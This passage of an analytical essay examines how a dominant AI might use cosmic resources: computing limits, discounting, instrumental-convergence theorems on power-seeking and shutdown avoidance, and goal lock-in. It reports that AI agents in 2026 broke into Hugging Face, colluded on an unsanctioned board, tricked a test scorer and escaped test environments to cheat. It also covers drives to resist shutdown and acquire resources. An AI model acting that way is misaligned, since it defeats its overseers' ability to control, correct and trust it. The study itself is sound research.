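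A fixed floor on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit also prevents a paradox. If that energy fell forever, an AI interested only in the total number of erasures would always do better by waiting a little longer, so it would never begin. With a floor, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, but the total number of erasures is also finite. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman derive a finite limit on all future computation in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating.

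### Why an AI need not be idle while it waits

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion. They first describe a model in which waiting does help. It has a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a power source, and a sky so large that no amount of heat can warm it. The power source can supply energy but cannot absorb entropy, so the entropy of the erased bits can go only into the sky. This takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit, where T is the sky's temperature. Waiting for the sky to cool therefore lets the machine erase more bits with the same energy.

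They argue that the real universe has many other places to put entropy. Stars are hot and planets are cold, so together they have less entropy than they would have if their heat were evenly spread. This gap between a system's actual entropy, S, and the highest it could have, S_max, is its negentropy. The system can absorb entropy from a memory until the gap closes:

number of bits erased = (S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)

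The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any date.

For example, suppose two blocks start at 400 K and 100 K, and each needs one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasing machine, which moves the memory's entropy into the colder block. When the process ends, both blocks are at 250 K and their combined entropy has risen by ln(250² ÷ (400 × 100)), or about 0.446 joules per kelvin. That is enough to erase 4.7 × 10²² bits, whether the erasing happens today or in a trillion years.

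The blocks still contain all their original energy, now evenly spread. The AI can erase more bits by running an engine between the warm blocks and the sky, and the timing of this step matters a great deal.

| How the AI uses the blocks | Bits erased |
|---|---|
| Lets heat flow between them, at any date | 4.7 × 10²² |
| Then lets their heat flow into today's sky | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Or keeps their heat until the sky reaches its floor | 2.0 × 10⁵⁵ |

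Bennett and colleagues compare a patient AI, which keeps the heat until the end, with a greedy one that exploits every small drop in the sky's temperature. The greedy AI gets almost nothing after its first round, because the number of bits it can erase after each drop is proportional to the square of the drop. If it acts twice as often, each drop is half as large, so each round erases a quarter as many bits and the total is halved.

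By contrast, letting heat flow between the blocks early does not change the total number of bits the AI can erase, because each bit it erases early leaves exactly one fewer to erase later. As Hanson puts it in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, there is no "penalty for early withdrawal". An AI would have a reason to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach, could stop heat leaking away, and had used up all the temperature differences and other imbalances within that matter.

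Even after its own matter had reached a single temperature, the AI could put off using the open sky as a heat sink. It could build an insulated box around empty space, which contains radiation at 2.7 K, and use the box as a new cold block. Heat that flowed into the box would stay under the AI's control. It could repeat this as long as it could find matter for more boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilisation another reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless.

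The two papers therefore agree that an AI wanting the most computation should gather matter, but they disagree about whether it should then go dormant. Bennett and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, because their result follows from the same laws that give Landauer's principle. Sandberg and colleagues mention that an ordered store of particle spins could be used instead of energy to erase information, and that very large black holes, which can be colder than today's background radiation, could absorb waste heat. But their figure of 10³⁰ assumes that the entropy goes into the background radiation. A gain of 10³⁰ is still possible despite the rebuttal. The last row of the table is far larger than the others, so an AI that could store heat perfectly would still do nearly all its erasing in the cold era.

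It is uncertain whether anyone could collect that gain. Bennett and colleagues point out that heat would pass into the background more and more slowly as the background radiation thinned out, that insulation has limits, and that their model ignores the finite size of atoms. If the last stage were impossible, an AI would lose nothing by using all its resources earlier.

They also stress an energy loss that the original paper mentions only in passing. Pushing a computation forward at a finite speed creates something like friction, and the energy lost in each step is inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. This favours running slowly. But if errors build up at a steady rate, a very slow computer uses too much energy correcting them, so an intermediate speed is best. Hanson concludes that aliens might run their computers slowly but should start as soon as possible. He adds that they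 would need to stay active enough to watch for attacks.

An AI could also find colder surroundings by moving. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026), which describes the case for aestivation as disputed, notes that an object 550 times as far from the sun as the Earth is would settle at about 12 K. A computer at 10 K can erase 30 times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. But a colder machine needs more surface to get rid of its heat, about 425 square metres per watt at 12 K compared with 0.001 at 300 K. The paper also discusses an analysis by Wright (2023), which finds that a civilisation short of matter does best to build close to its star and run hot, because doubling the output of a complete shell by making it larger and colder takes sixteen times the mass. Whether an AI would choose cold computing therefore depends on whether it ran short of energy or of matter first.

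### How impatience changes the answer

So far the AI has cared only about the total amount of computation and not about when it happens. Economists usually describe impatience with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for resources such as energy or goods, and δ is pure impatience, the rate at which the agent discounts utility itself. The other term, ηg, accounts for an extra unit usually mattering less to someone who already has a lot. Resources grow at rate g, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when the agent becomes 1 percent richer. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) cites a δ of 0.2 percent and an η of 1.24, values chosen to give a discount rate of 2 percent. These imply growth of about 1.45 percent a year, since 0.2 + 1.24 × 1.45 is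 about 2.

For an AI, η depends on its utility function. If its utility each year equals the number of paperclips it makes that year, η is zero, because the millionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first. If its utility is the square root of that number, η is 0.5.

An AI's resources can grow at most with the cube of time, so over cosmic timescales the growth rate g falls towards zero and the discount rate r falls towards δ. In the climate example, the discount rate would fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) similarly finds that discount rates decline in an economy with limited growth.

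If r stays constant, a benefit t years away is worth e^(−rt) times as much as the same benefit now. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls this multiplier the discount factor: the most an agent would give up today to gain one unit later. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so nothing an AI does there can happen for at least 2.5 million years. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the factor is

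e^(−0.01 × 2,500,000) = e^(−25,000) ≈ 10^(−10,857)

No physical reward is large enough to offset this discounting. Even if a probe secured all 10⁷⁰ joules of mass-energy in the affectable universe, the AI would value them at less than one joule today, by a wide margin. It would therefore not send probes to Andromeda for what they could produce there. An AI with a discount rate of zero would send them, because it would value energy there as much as energy at home.

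An AI with a small positive discount rate could still find it worthwhile to send a probe to Andromeda. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching one fusion probe at 80 percent of light speed takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. If Andromeda's stars shine about as brightly as the Milky Way's, the energy they would supply is worth more than the energy spent on the launch as long as the discount rate is below about 0.002 percent a year.

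An impatient AI might still spread a long way within its own galaxy. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, the energy from a star like the sun would justify launching a probe if the journey took less than about 3,500 years. Neighbouring stars in our part of the Milky Way are only a few light years apart, so each short trip would be worthwhile. After reaching one star, the AI would face much the same choice about the next, and it could cross the whole galaxy this way even though it now places almost no value on the far side. If the AI values resources wherever they are, its impatience mainly limits how far it would travel in one journey.

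Saving energy until the universe cools requires far more patience. Each year of waiting makes a joule go further by only about one part in 17 billion. An AI with an annual discount rate above that, about 0.000000006 percent, would do better to spend the joule now. Risk has the same effect as discounting, so an AI would gain by waiting for the cold era only if its yearly risk of being destroyed or losing its resources were below one in 17 billion. At a yearly risk of one in a million, it would have about an 8 percent chance of keeping its resources for 2.5 million years.

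Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to be patient for several reasons. A civilisation that has dealt with its main dangers has less cause to fear losing what it saves. Only patient civilisations would undertake projects lasting millions of years, so any civilisation we found spread across many galaxies would probably be patient. This last point is about which civilisations we should expect to see. It does not show that a particular dominant AI would be patient, since an impatient one might never leave its galaxy.

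Another of their arguments depends on whether the AI measures time by its own experience or by the calendar. An AI that discounts by the time it experiences could switch itself off for a trillion years without experiencing any delay, so the only drawback of waiting would be the risk. An AI whose utility function refers to calendar dates would gain nothing from switching itself off. Two AIs with the same discount rate could therefore behave in opposite ways.

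There is also a moral argument for patience. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) describes a school of thought, going back to Ramsey, that rejects discounting the welfare of later generations except for the chance that a calamity will prevent them from benefiting. The argument is about what a fair planner should do, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could understand it and still be impatient.

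### Discount rates that fall over time

A discount rate need not stay constant, and the way it changes can matter more than its starting value. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to two discount rates, 1 percent and zero. For a benefit 2.5 million years away, its average discount factor is half of e^(−25,000) plus half of 1, which is almost exactly 0.5. The economist Martin Weitzman used this kind of reasoning in 1998 to argue for discounting the far future at the lowest possible rate. If the possible rates instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 percent, the factor becomes

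1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × 2,500,000) = 1/25,001

Under hyperbolic discounting, the AI would value Andromeda's energy 1/25,001 as much as the same amount of energy today, which is easily enough to justify sending a probe.

An AI whose discount rate is high for the near future and low for the distant future might be bad at saving. It would prefer to spend today and start saving later, but when that time came, it would again prefer to put off saving. Unless it could bind itself to a plan, it might launch probes to distant galaxies and still use up its energy at home.

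Researchers have measured discounting in today's language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire for people and found them much more patient than humans. It estimated that a reward a year away keeps about 63 percent of its value for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but about 17 percent for the human comparison group. Answers about money over months or years are weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do over millions of years, but they show that a trained AI need not discount at a constant rate or share human impatience.

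### What a year of delay costs

An AI that wanted distant galaxies would have one physical reason to hurry. The expansion of space carries about three reachable galaxies out of range each year, or about one part in five billion of the total. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters and that it gives humanity no reason for "a grand strategy of haste". By his estimates, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 percent. After a billion years the loss would be about 20 percent.

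A patient AI should accept a delay that brings even a tiny improvement. A year of safety checks would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one part in five billion. Developing faster probes could justify a much longer wait. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes launched at 99 percent of light speed can reach more than five times as many galaxies as those launched at 80 percent. Even if the faster probes took a billion years to develop, the AI would still reach far more galaxies than if it had launched the slower ones immediately.

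*To reduce astronomical waste* also concludes that it is best to take plenty of time to prepare and then travel as fast as possible. A commenter objected that settling the nearest galaxies early would provide far more resources for research. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) supports a version of this objection, finding that it is effective to expand slowly nearby to gather resources for fast expansion farther away. A dominant AI could therefore start early close to home and still delay its expansion to distant galaxies.

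Waiting would be riskier if a dominant AI had rivals. Sandberg finds that when two groups from the same species race to settle the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. A dominant AI would have no such rival from its own civilisation, but it could not rule out that an alien civilisation was expanding towards it.

The loss of galaxies would hardly matter to an AI with a discount rate of 1 percent a year, because discounting reduces the value of a delayed benefit 50 million times faster than the expansion of space puts galaxies out of reach.

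### What the AI's preferences decide

Different preferences would lead to quite different uses of the same resources:

| What the AI wants | Matter nearby | Other galaxies | Saving for the cold era |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much computation as possible, at any date | Takes control of it early | Sends probes after careful preparation | Yes, if it can store heat and its risks are tiny |
| As much as possible, discounted at a constant 1 percent a year | Takes control of it early and may spread from star to star | Does not send probes for what they yield | No |
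| A fixed amount of computation, at any date | Takes what it needs | Has no need of them if its own matter is enough | Perhaps, since waiting could make a small stock sufficient |

The third AI resembles a possible civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues mention, which stays at home because local resources will eventually satisfy it. They consider this risky because a more expansive civilisation might arrive in the meantime.

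None of these AIs could erase more bits than its negentropy allowed. That limit would apply to any goal that requires irreversible work, and Bennett and colleagues note that it applies as much to moving matter around for a galaxy-sized work of art as to computing. Physics also determines how fast an AI could gain by waiting and how fast galaxies move out of reach. Both rates are so slow that even slight impatience outweighs them, so someone who knew all the physics but not the AI's discount rate could not tell whether it would spend its resources within a few thousand years or keep most of them for trillions.

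## Whether almost any goal leads to acquiring power and resources

The arguments about expansion and saving mostly assume an AI that wants matter, energy or computation. A dominant AI might instead want to calculate pi, protect forests or count sand. This difference matters less if instrumental convergence is true, meaning that AIs with almost any goal would want power and resources as a means to it. Some theorems support part of this claim, but they leave out a good deal. Whether a dominant AI would keep expanding also depends heavily on how its utility increases with its resources.

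### The shared instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, unless its designers took special care, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists the six drives Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to have. They would seek to improve themselves, be rational, preserve their utility functions, prevent counterfeit utility, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. An AI would produce counterfeit utility if, for example, it raised the number on its paperclip counter without making any paperclips. Omohundro called the drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

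In 2012, Bostrom listed five things that would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. His argument about survival is typical. An AI whose goal extends into the future can do more for that goal later if it still exists, so it has an instrumental reason to survive.

Bostrom allows that better reasoning and more resources are not worth pursuing for every agent. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with poor technology may use up more in gathering resources than it gains, and an agent's strong rivals may already have taken everything. A superintelligent singleton would have no rivals, and mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted. Bostrom therefore expects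 that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead such an AI to spread in all directions until the expansion of space stopped it.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states part of this argument mathematically. In its model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions, and in each state it receives a reward, a number representing how desirable that state is for the agent. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, so a γ close to 1 means that the agent is patient. An optimal agent chooses the actions that give it the highest total discounted reward.

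Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and handcuffs take it away. To measure the power an agent has in a state *s*, they imagine many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent could do from *s* under each one, and take the average:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ best total reward from *s* − reward in *s* itself ]

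They subtract the reward in *s* because the agent is already there and cannot change that. The factor at the front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

In the main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can never go back. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either of them or move between them. The left room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other on the next step.

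Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient. After shutdown, it receives that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right room it can pick the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the left room the average is 7/12, because the agent cannot stay in one of the two states and can be there at most half the time.

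These averages depend on which reward functions we consider likely. If we were sure that the agent wanted to be shut down, shutdown would count as giving it the most power. To avoid judging which reward functions are likely, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards, reassign them to the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action.

For example, take the rewards 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0 and distribute them among shutdown and the four states in the rooms. There are 120 ways to do this. An agent that cares about its average reward over unlimited time would choose as follows:

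| Destination | What the agent can do there | Power of a very patient agent | Permutations in which it is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Remain in one state | 1/2 | 30 |
| Left room | Stay in one state, or alternate between two | 7/12 | 30 |
| Right room | Stay in either of two states, or alternate | 2/3 | 60 |

The right room is best twice as often as the left room. The theorem shows that for any set of rewards, at least as many assignments of those rewards to states favour the right room as favour the left. If an assignment makes the left room better, exchanging the rewards of the left room's states with those of their counterparts on the right makes the right room better. Each assignment that favours the left is therefore paired with a different one that favours the right.

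The same proof works wherever the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. Leaving ties aside, the action that keeps more options open is then optimal for at least half of the permutations, however patient the agent is. Turner and colleagues also prove that, for any given state, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward ends up elsewhere under most permutations. Since such an agent cannot leave shutdown, it tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player about to meet a ghost can die now or go on to reach thousands of other final situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

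*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the weak "at least half" result. It shows that if each assignment favouring one outcome can be turned into *n* different assignments favouring the alternatives, then at least *n* times as many assignments favour the alternatives. In the rooms example, the agent could stay forever in three states besides shutdown. If an assignment makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any of these three makes it better to keep running. At least three-quarters of the permutations therefore favour avoiding shutdown, and in the table the share is exactly that, 90 out of 120. With a thousand such alternatives, it would be at least 99.9 percent.

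Turner and Tadepalli also drop the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. Their result requires only a "retargetable" decision-maker, meaning one that changes its choice when someone changes a setting such as its reward function. The result doesn't cover a system that does the same thing whatever its settings.

Neither paper proves that an AI would gather resources or take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power, in their sense, will disempower others.

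### Whether random desires favour survival and resources

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. If "power" means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Gallow says free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them.

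He then asks what an AI would do if its desires were random. He assigns each possible complete history of the world a random number for how well it satisfies the AI. The numbers all have the same average, are as likely to be above it as below it by any given amount, and are independent, so knowing how much the AI likes one history doesn't help predict how much it likes another. The AI is then equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

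When there are more than two options, however, Gallow finds that three kinds of choice each have a probability above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of options.

The AI tends to favor choices that leave less to chance. The good and bad outcomes of a gamble partly cancel out, while a plan with a certain outcome can be very good or very bad for the AI. The certain plan is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's three-option examples, the AI chooses the option that leaves least to chance about 38 percent of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29 percent of the time.

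A second kind of choice preserves the AI's desires, and a third allows more choices later. Suppose, for example, that the AI is offered a different prize every day for 100 days, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. There is only a 1 percent chance that the first day's prize is its favourite, so it will almost certainly wait.

Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false. He points out that an AI that likes having more choices may still take deadly risks. For example, it might have to choose between staying safe, which ends the game, and playing Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. If the game can last ten rounds, ten of the AI's eleven possible plans begin with pulling the trigger. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires that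 commits to a whole plan in advance will therefore probably pull the trigger.

A commenter on an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that its result about pairs of plans doesn't answer the question, because any two complete plans can be equally likely to be best even though nearly all of the best plans start the same way. For example, suppose an AI on a line has ten turns. It can move one step per turn, or spend the first turn building an engine that lets it move up to ten steps on each later turn. It can reach 21 positions without the engine and 181 with it. If the AI cares only about where it ends up, and each of the 181 positions is equally likely to be its favourite, it needs the engine in 160 cases, or about 88 percent.

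Gallow answered that more plans begin by gaining power, but their results are often less predictable, and he had "no idea" which effect would matter more in the commenter's own example. The line has no uncertainty, but it assumes that the AI doesn't care how it reaches its position. Gallow allows for an AI that cares about every detail of history. Suppose the engine made each step ten times longer without giving the AI more moves to choose from. If the AI's desires about every possible route were independent, it would be no more likely to build the engine than to make any other opening move.

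Whether an AI with random desires would gather resources therefore depends on the structure of those desires, and Gallow's assumption of independence is hard to defend. An AI that strongly desires a world with a million paperclips would presumably desire a world with a million and one almost as much. The commenter suggested assigning similar values to similar worlds, and expected that most AIs with such desires would improve their technology and gather resources early. Gallow replied to critics that he had picked the most natural distribution he could find, and asked what they would use instead.

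Realism helps critics of instrumental convergence as well as its defenders. Another commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training produces, and that nobody has shown that distribution to be dangerous. The theorem of Turner and colleagues has the same weakness as Gallow's model, because it exchanges the rewards of any two states as if all states were unrelated.

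Clark argues, without assuming random desires, that if a goal takes time to achieve, then by definition an AI that is shut down too early achieves less of it. This gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever other goals it could have had. Clark accepts, however, that this shows only the direction of the incentive and not its size, so it doesn't predict what the AI would do. An AI that wants a forest protected would lose something if switched off, but it might lose very little if competent rangers would still protect the forest.

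### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The third is that they would pursue so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad's own attitude to money illustrates the difference. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes for a salary every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

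The best reply comes from a model that includes such competing concerns. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions and assume that an AI's utility is the sum of its utilities in all of them. Suppose it could take resources from one region, such as a forest, and use them elsewhere. If taking them yields more resources than it uses up, every optimal plan includes doing so whenever

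best result elsewhere with the forest's resources − best result elsewhere without them > the most that the forest's condition could matter to the AI

Suppose the forest's resources would add 8 units to the AI's utility if used elsewhere. If the forest's condition could change that utility by at most 5 units, the AI takes the resources. If it could change it by 10, the theorem doesn't determine whether the AI takes them. An AI that is indifferent to the forest takes the resources whenever they are of any use to it.

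This is only a partial answer to Thorstad. It shows that a small concern for others may not restrain an AI if the gain is large enough, but it also confirms his main point that the outcome depends on how the AI weighs its other concerns against the gain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI would not leave the Earth alone just because space has far more energy. The AI could take both, and each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. But this again assumes that the AI cares little about what it would destroy.

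Thorstad also has a counterexample to the counting argument. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which an AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but cannot leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room's options, so the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states and the two rooms have four between them. An agent with one favourite state, equally likely to be any of the hundred, would go to Dreamland 96 percent of the time. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, we could make AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland.

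A defender can reply that counting one sheep is much like counting another, so an intelligent agent would regard all of Dreamland as more or less one option. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but notes that we would then have to know which differences the agent cares about before counting its options. That requires knowing something about the agent's goals, whereas the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require no such knowledge.

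Another possible reply is that Dreamland might not be harmless. The model assumes that nothing an AI does there affects the outside world, but a real computer needs energy and protection. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence without rivals could benefit from far more resources than the minimum needed to run its mind and a virtual world. With more resources it could think faster, keep going for longer, and build backups and defences.

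Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He argues that a superintelligence with even moderately good training would similarly learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being shut down. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to choose good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Information about an AI's training should therefore count for much more than the number of permutations that favour seeking power.

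Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds, which he presents as evidence that AI systems need not pursue a goal at any cost. However, a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act when working on its own for days.

Several incidents in 2026 provide better evidence about behaviour. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents worked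 together for days to trick the program scoring the test. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the scoring worked. METR also points to similar incidents reported by Anthropic, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and has documented dozens more across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents show that AI agents will take access nobody gave them when it helps with a task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the agents had similar training and were working on tasks that people had set them, so the incidents do not show that most goals would have this effect. They also do not show agents seeking power beyond what the task required. METR's *June 2026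 progress report*, published before the attack, said that METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### What the theorem implies for a dominant AI

A dominant AI already controls the world, so it would not need to take power from anyone on Earth. The remaining question is whether it would gather the resources of other stars and galaxies. An AI that did so could still do almost everything it could have done with one star, and a great deal more. The theorem applies in roughly this situation, and because expanding adds an enormous number of possibilities, close to 100 percent of permutations would favour it.

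Acquiring resources does not always keep options open. An AI that sent machines to other galaxies could not later choose to have left them untouched. The theorem also implies caution about destroying things. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. By the same reasoning, a dominant AI with no immediate need for an unusual planet would tend not to dismantle it first.

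*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives another reason to take the argument more seriously for a single dominant AI. According to the paper, the idea that agents seek power often has limited predictive value, because we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. For instance, a telescope gives more power to an AI that wants to understand the universe, and a mine gives more to one that wants to build paperclips. The idea is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an AI that could have both the telescope and the mine would not have to choose between them.

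### How much would be enough

The theorem counts goals without considering how strongly an AI would want more once it had a lot. This depends on the shape of its utility function, which matters most when expansion is risky. Distant machines might malfunction or rebel, for example, or the AI might attract the attention of a hostile alien civilisation. Suppose an AI controls 100 stars and has a chance to double that, but with probability *p* the attempt will cost it everything. If having nothing is worth zero to it, it should go ahead as long as

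(1 − *p*) × utility of 200 stars > utility of 100 stars

The largest risk it would accept is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the two utilities:

| Utility of having R stars | Largest risk accepted to go from 100 to 200 | Largest risk accepted to go from 1 billion to 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 50% |
| √R | 29% | 29% |
| R ÷ (R + 1) | 0.5% | One in 2 billion |
| 1 with one star or more, otherwise 0 | None | None |

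An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would want to expand without limit, but it would also be the most likely to ruin itself. If someone offered it a 51 percent chance of doubling everything it had and a 49 percent chance of losing it all, it would accept, and accept again after each win. Its chance of surviving ten such gambles is about 0.1 percent. An AI whose utility is the square root of its resources would also want to expand without limit, but it would refuse any such gamble with less than a 71 percent chance of success.

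With the third utility function, R ÷ (R + 1), utility approaches 1 but never reaches it. Another star always adds some utility, so the AI would keep expanding if this were free and completely safe. With even a small risk, it would eventually stop. If each doubling of its resources carried a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the AI would stop at roughly half a million stars, a tiny fraction of the 10²¹ or more in the affectable universe. The AI with utility proportional to resources would keep expanding despite the same risk.

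Bostrom gives two reasons why an AI with modest goals might still expand. Once self-copying probes exist, expansion takes so few resources that even a slight benefit could justify it. And an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around the planet and computers to work out how to run it better. He also mentions reasons a singleton might decline to develop a technology, some of which apply to expansion. It might have no use for the technology, or fear that the technology would threaten its internal stability.

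Impatience alone would not make an AI stop acquiring resources at a particular date, for the same reason that an impatient AI could still spread from star to star. Bostrom notes that a constant discount rate reduces the present value of the resources a far-future probe would gain, and of the resources needed to launch it, by about the same factor.

### Wanting to be sure

Even an AI with a small, fixed goal could keep using resources after it appears to have met that goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still be slightly unsure whether it had counted correctly or whether every paperclip met the specification, so it could use more resources to check repeatedly. Each check would make less difference than the last, but if the AI had no other goal and checking had no downside, it would always have a reason to check again.

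A very small downside to checking would be enough to change this. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at one in a thousand and each check makes it ten times smaller. If each check also had a one-in-a-trillion chance of damaging a paperclip, the AI would stop after nine checks, because the tenth would do more harm than good. The AI would check endlessly only if it treated any gain in probability as worth pursuing and if checking never put the result at risk.

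How many resources an AI would gather also depends on how long it wants its paperclips to last. If it wants 32 paperclips to exist on Friday, it has no use for anything after Friday, but if it wants them to exist for ten million years, it has a strong reason to protect them. With a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, the paperclips would have only a 0.005 percent chance of lasting that long. Better defences that cut the yearly risk to one in a billion would raise that chance to 99 percent. So an AI that wanted something tiny to last for a very long time might gather far more resources than one that wanted something huge to exist briefly.

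The AI with 32 paperclips could also reach a point where more resources would make no difference to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an AI is indifferent to a region and can take resources there without any lasting loss, at least one of its optimal plans does so. They can prove that all of its optimal plans do so only if the resources make a better result possible. A fully satisfied AI would therefore be equally content to expand or to stay where it is, and the theory does not determine which it would do. Designing an AI to accept any plan that is good enough would not rule out expansion either, since a plan to fill the galaxy with machines might also be good enough.

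Even a very weak additional preference could decide whether an AI stops acquiring resources. Suppose an AI has the utility function R ÷ (R + 1), where R is the number of stars it uses, and also places a value of one trillionth on leaving each star undisturbed. Once it has a million stars, another one would add only about a trillionth to its utility, so it leaves the rest alone. An AI with the same preference but with utility proportional to its resources would still want every star it could reach, because each one would be worth a trillion times more to it in use than undisturbed.

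## Whether the goals of a dominant AI would last

An AI that sends probes on a journey of several billion years, or saves energy until the universe is colder, benefits only if it still has the same goals at the end. If its goals last, the world is in lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, here the goals that govern it, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. If they change, we could predict little about the world a billion years later, even if we knew exactly what goals the AI had when it took control.

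### The argument for lock-in

The most detailed case for lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by the research organisation Forethought. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

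The argument starts with how goals are stored. Writing preserves goals badly, because readers have to guess how the writer would have judged cases that never came up. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. But an institution could teach an AGI its goals in great detail, store the AGI's whole mind, and run a copy whenever it needed a judgement. The copy could be exact because the mind is digital.

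To get their work done, institutions today rely on people who also want status, safety and a private life. AGI systems could do every task an institution needs, and the institution's builders could design them to care only about its goals and test whether they do.

The last step is preventing disruption. An institution far stronger than everyone else could store copies of everything important around the world, and later on other planets. The largest natural disasters threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, so an AI civilisation with nuclear power could survive them. The institution could also have the resources to monitor anyone who might build a weapon of mass destruction or a rival power.

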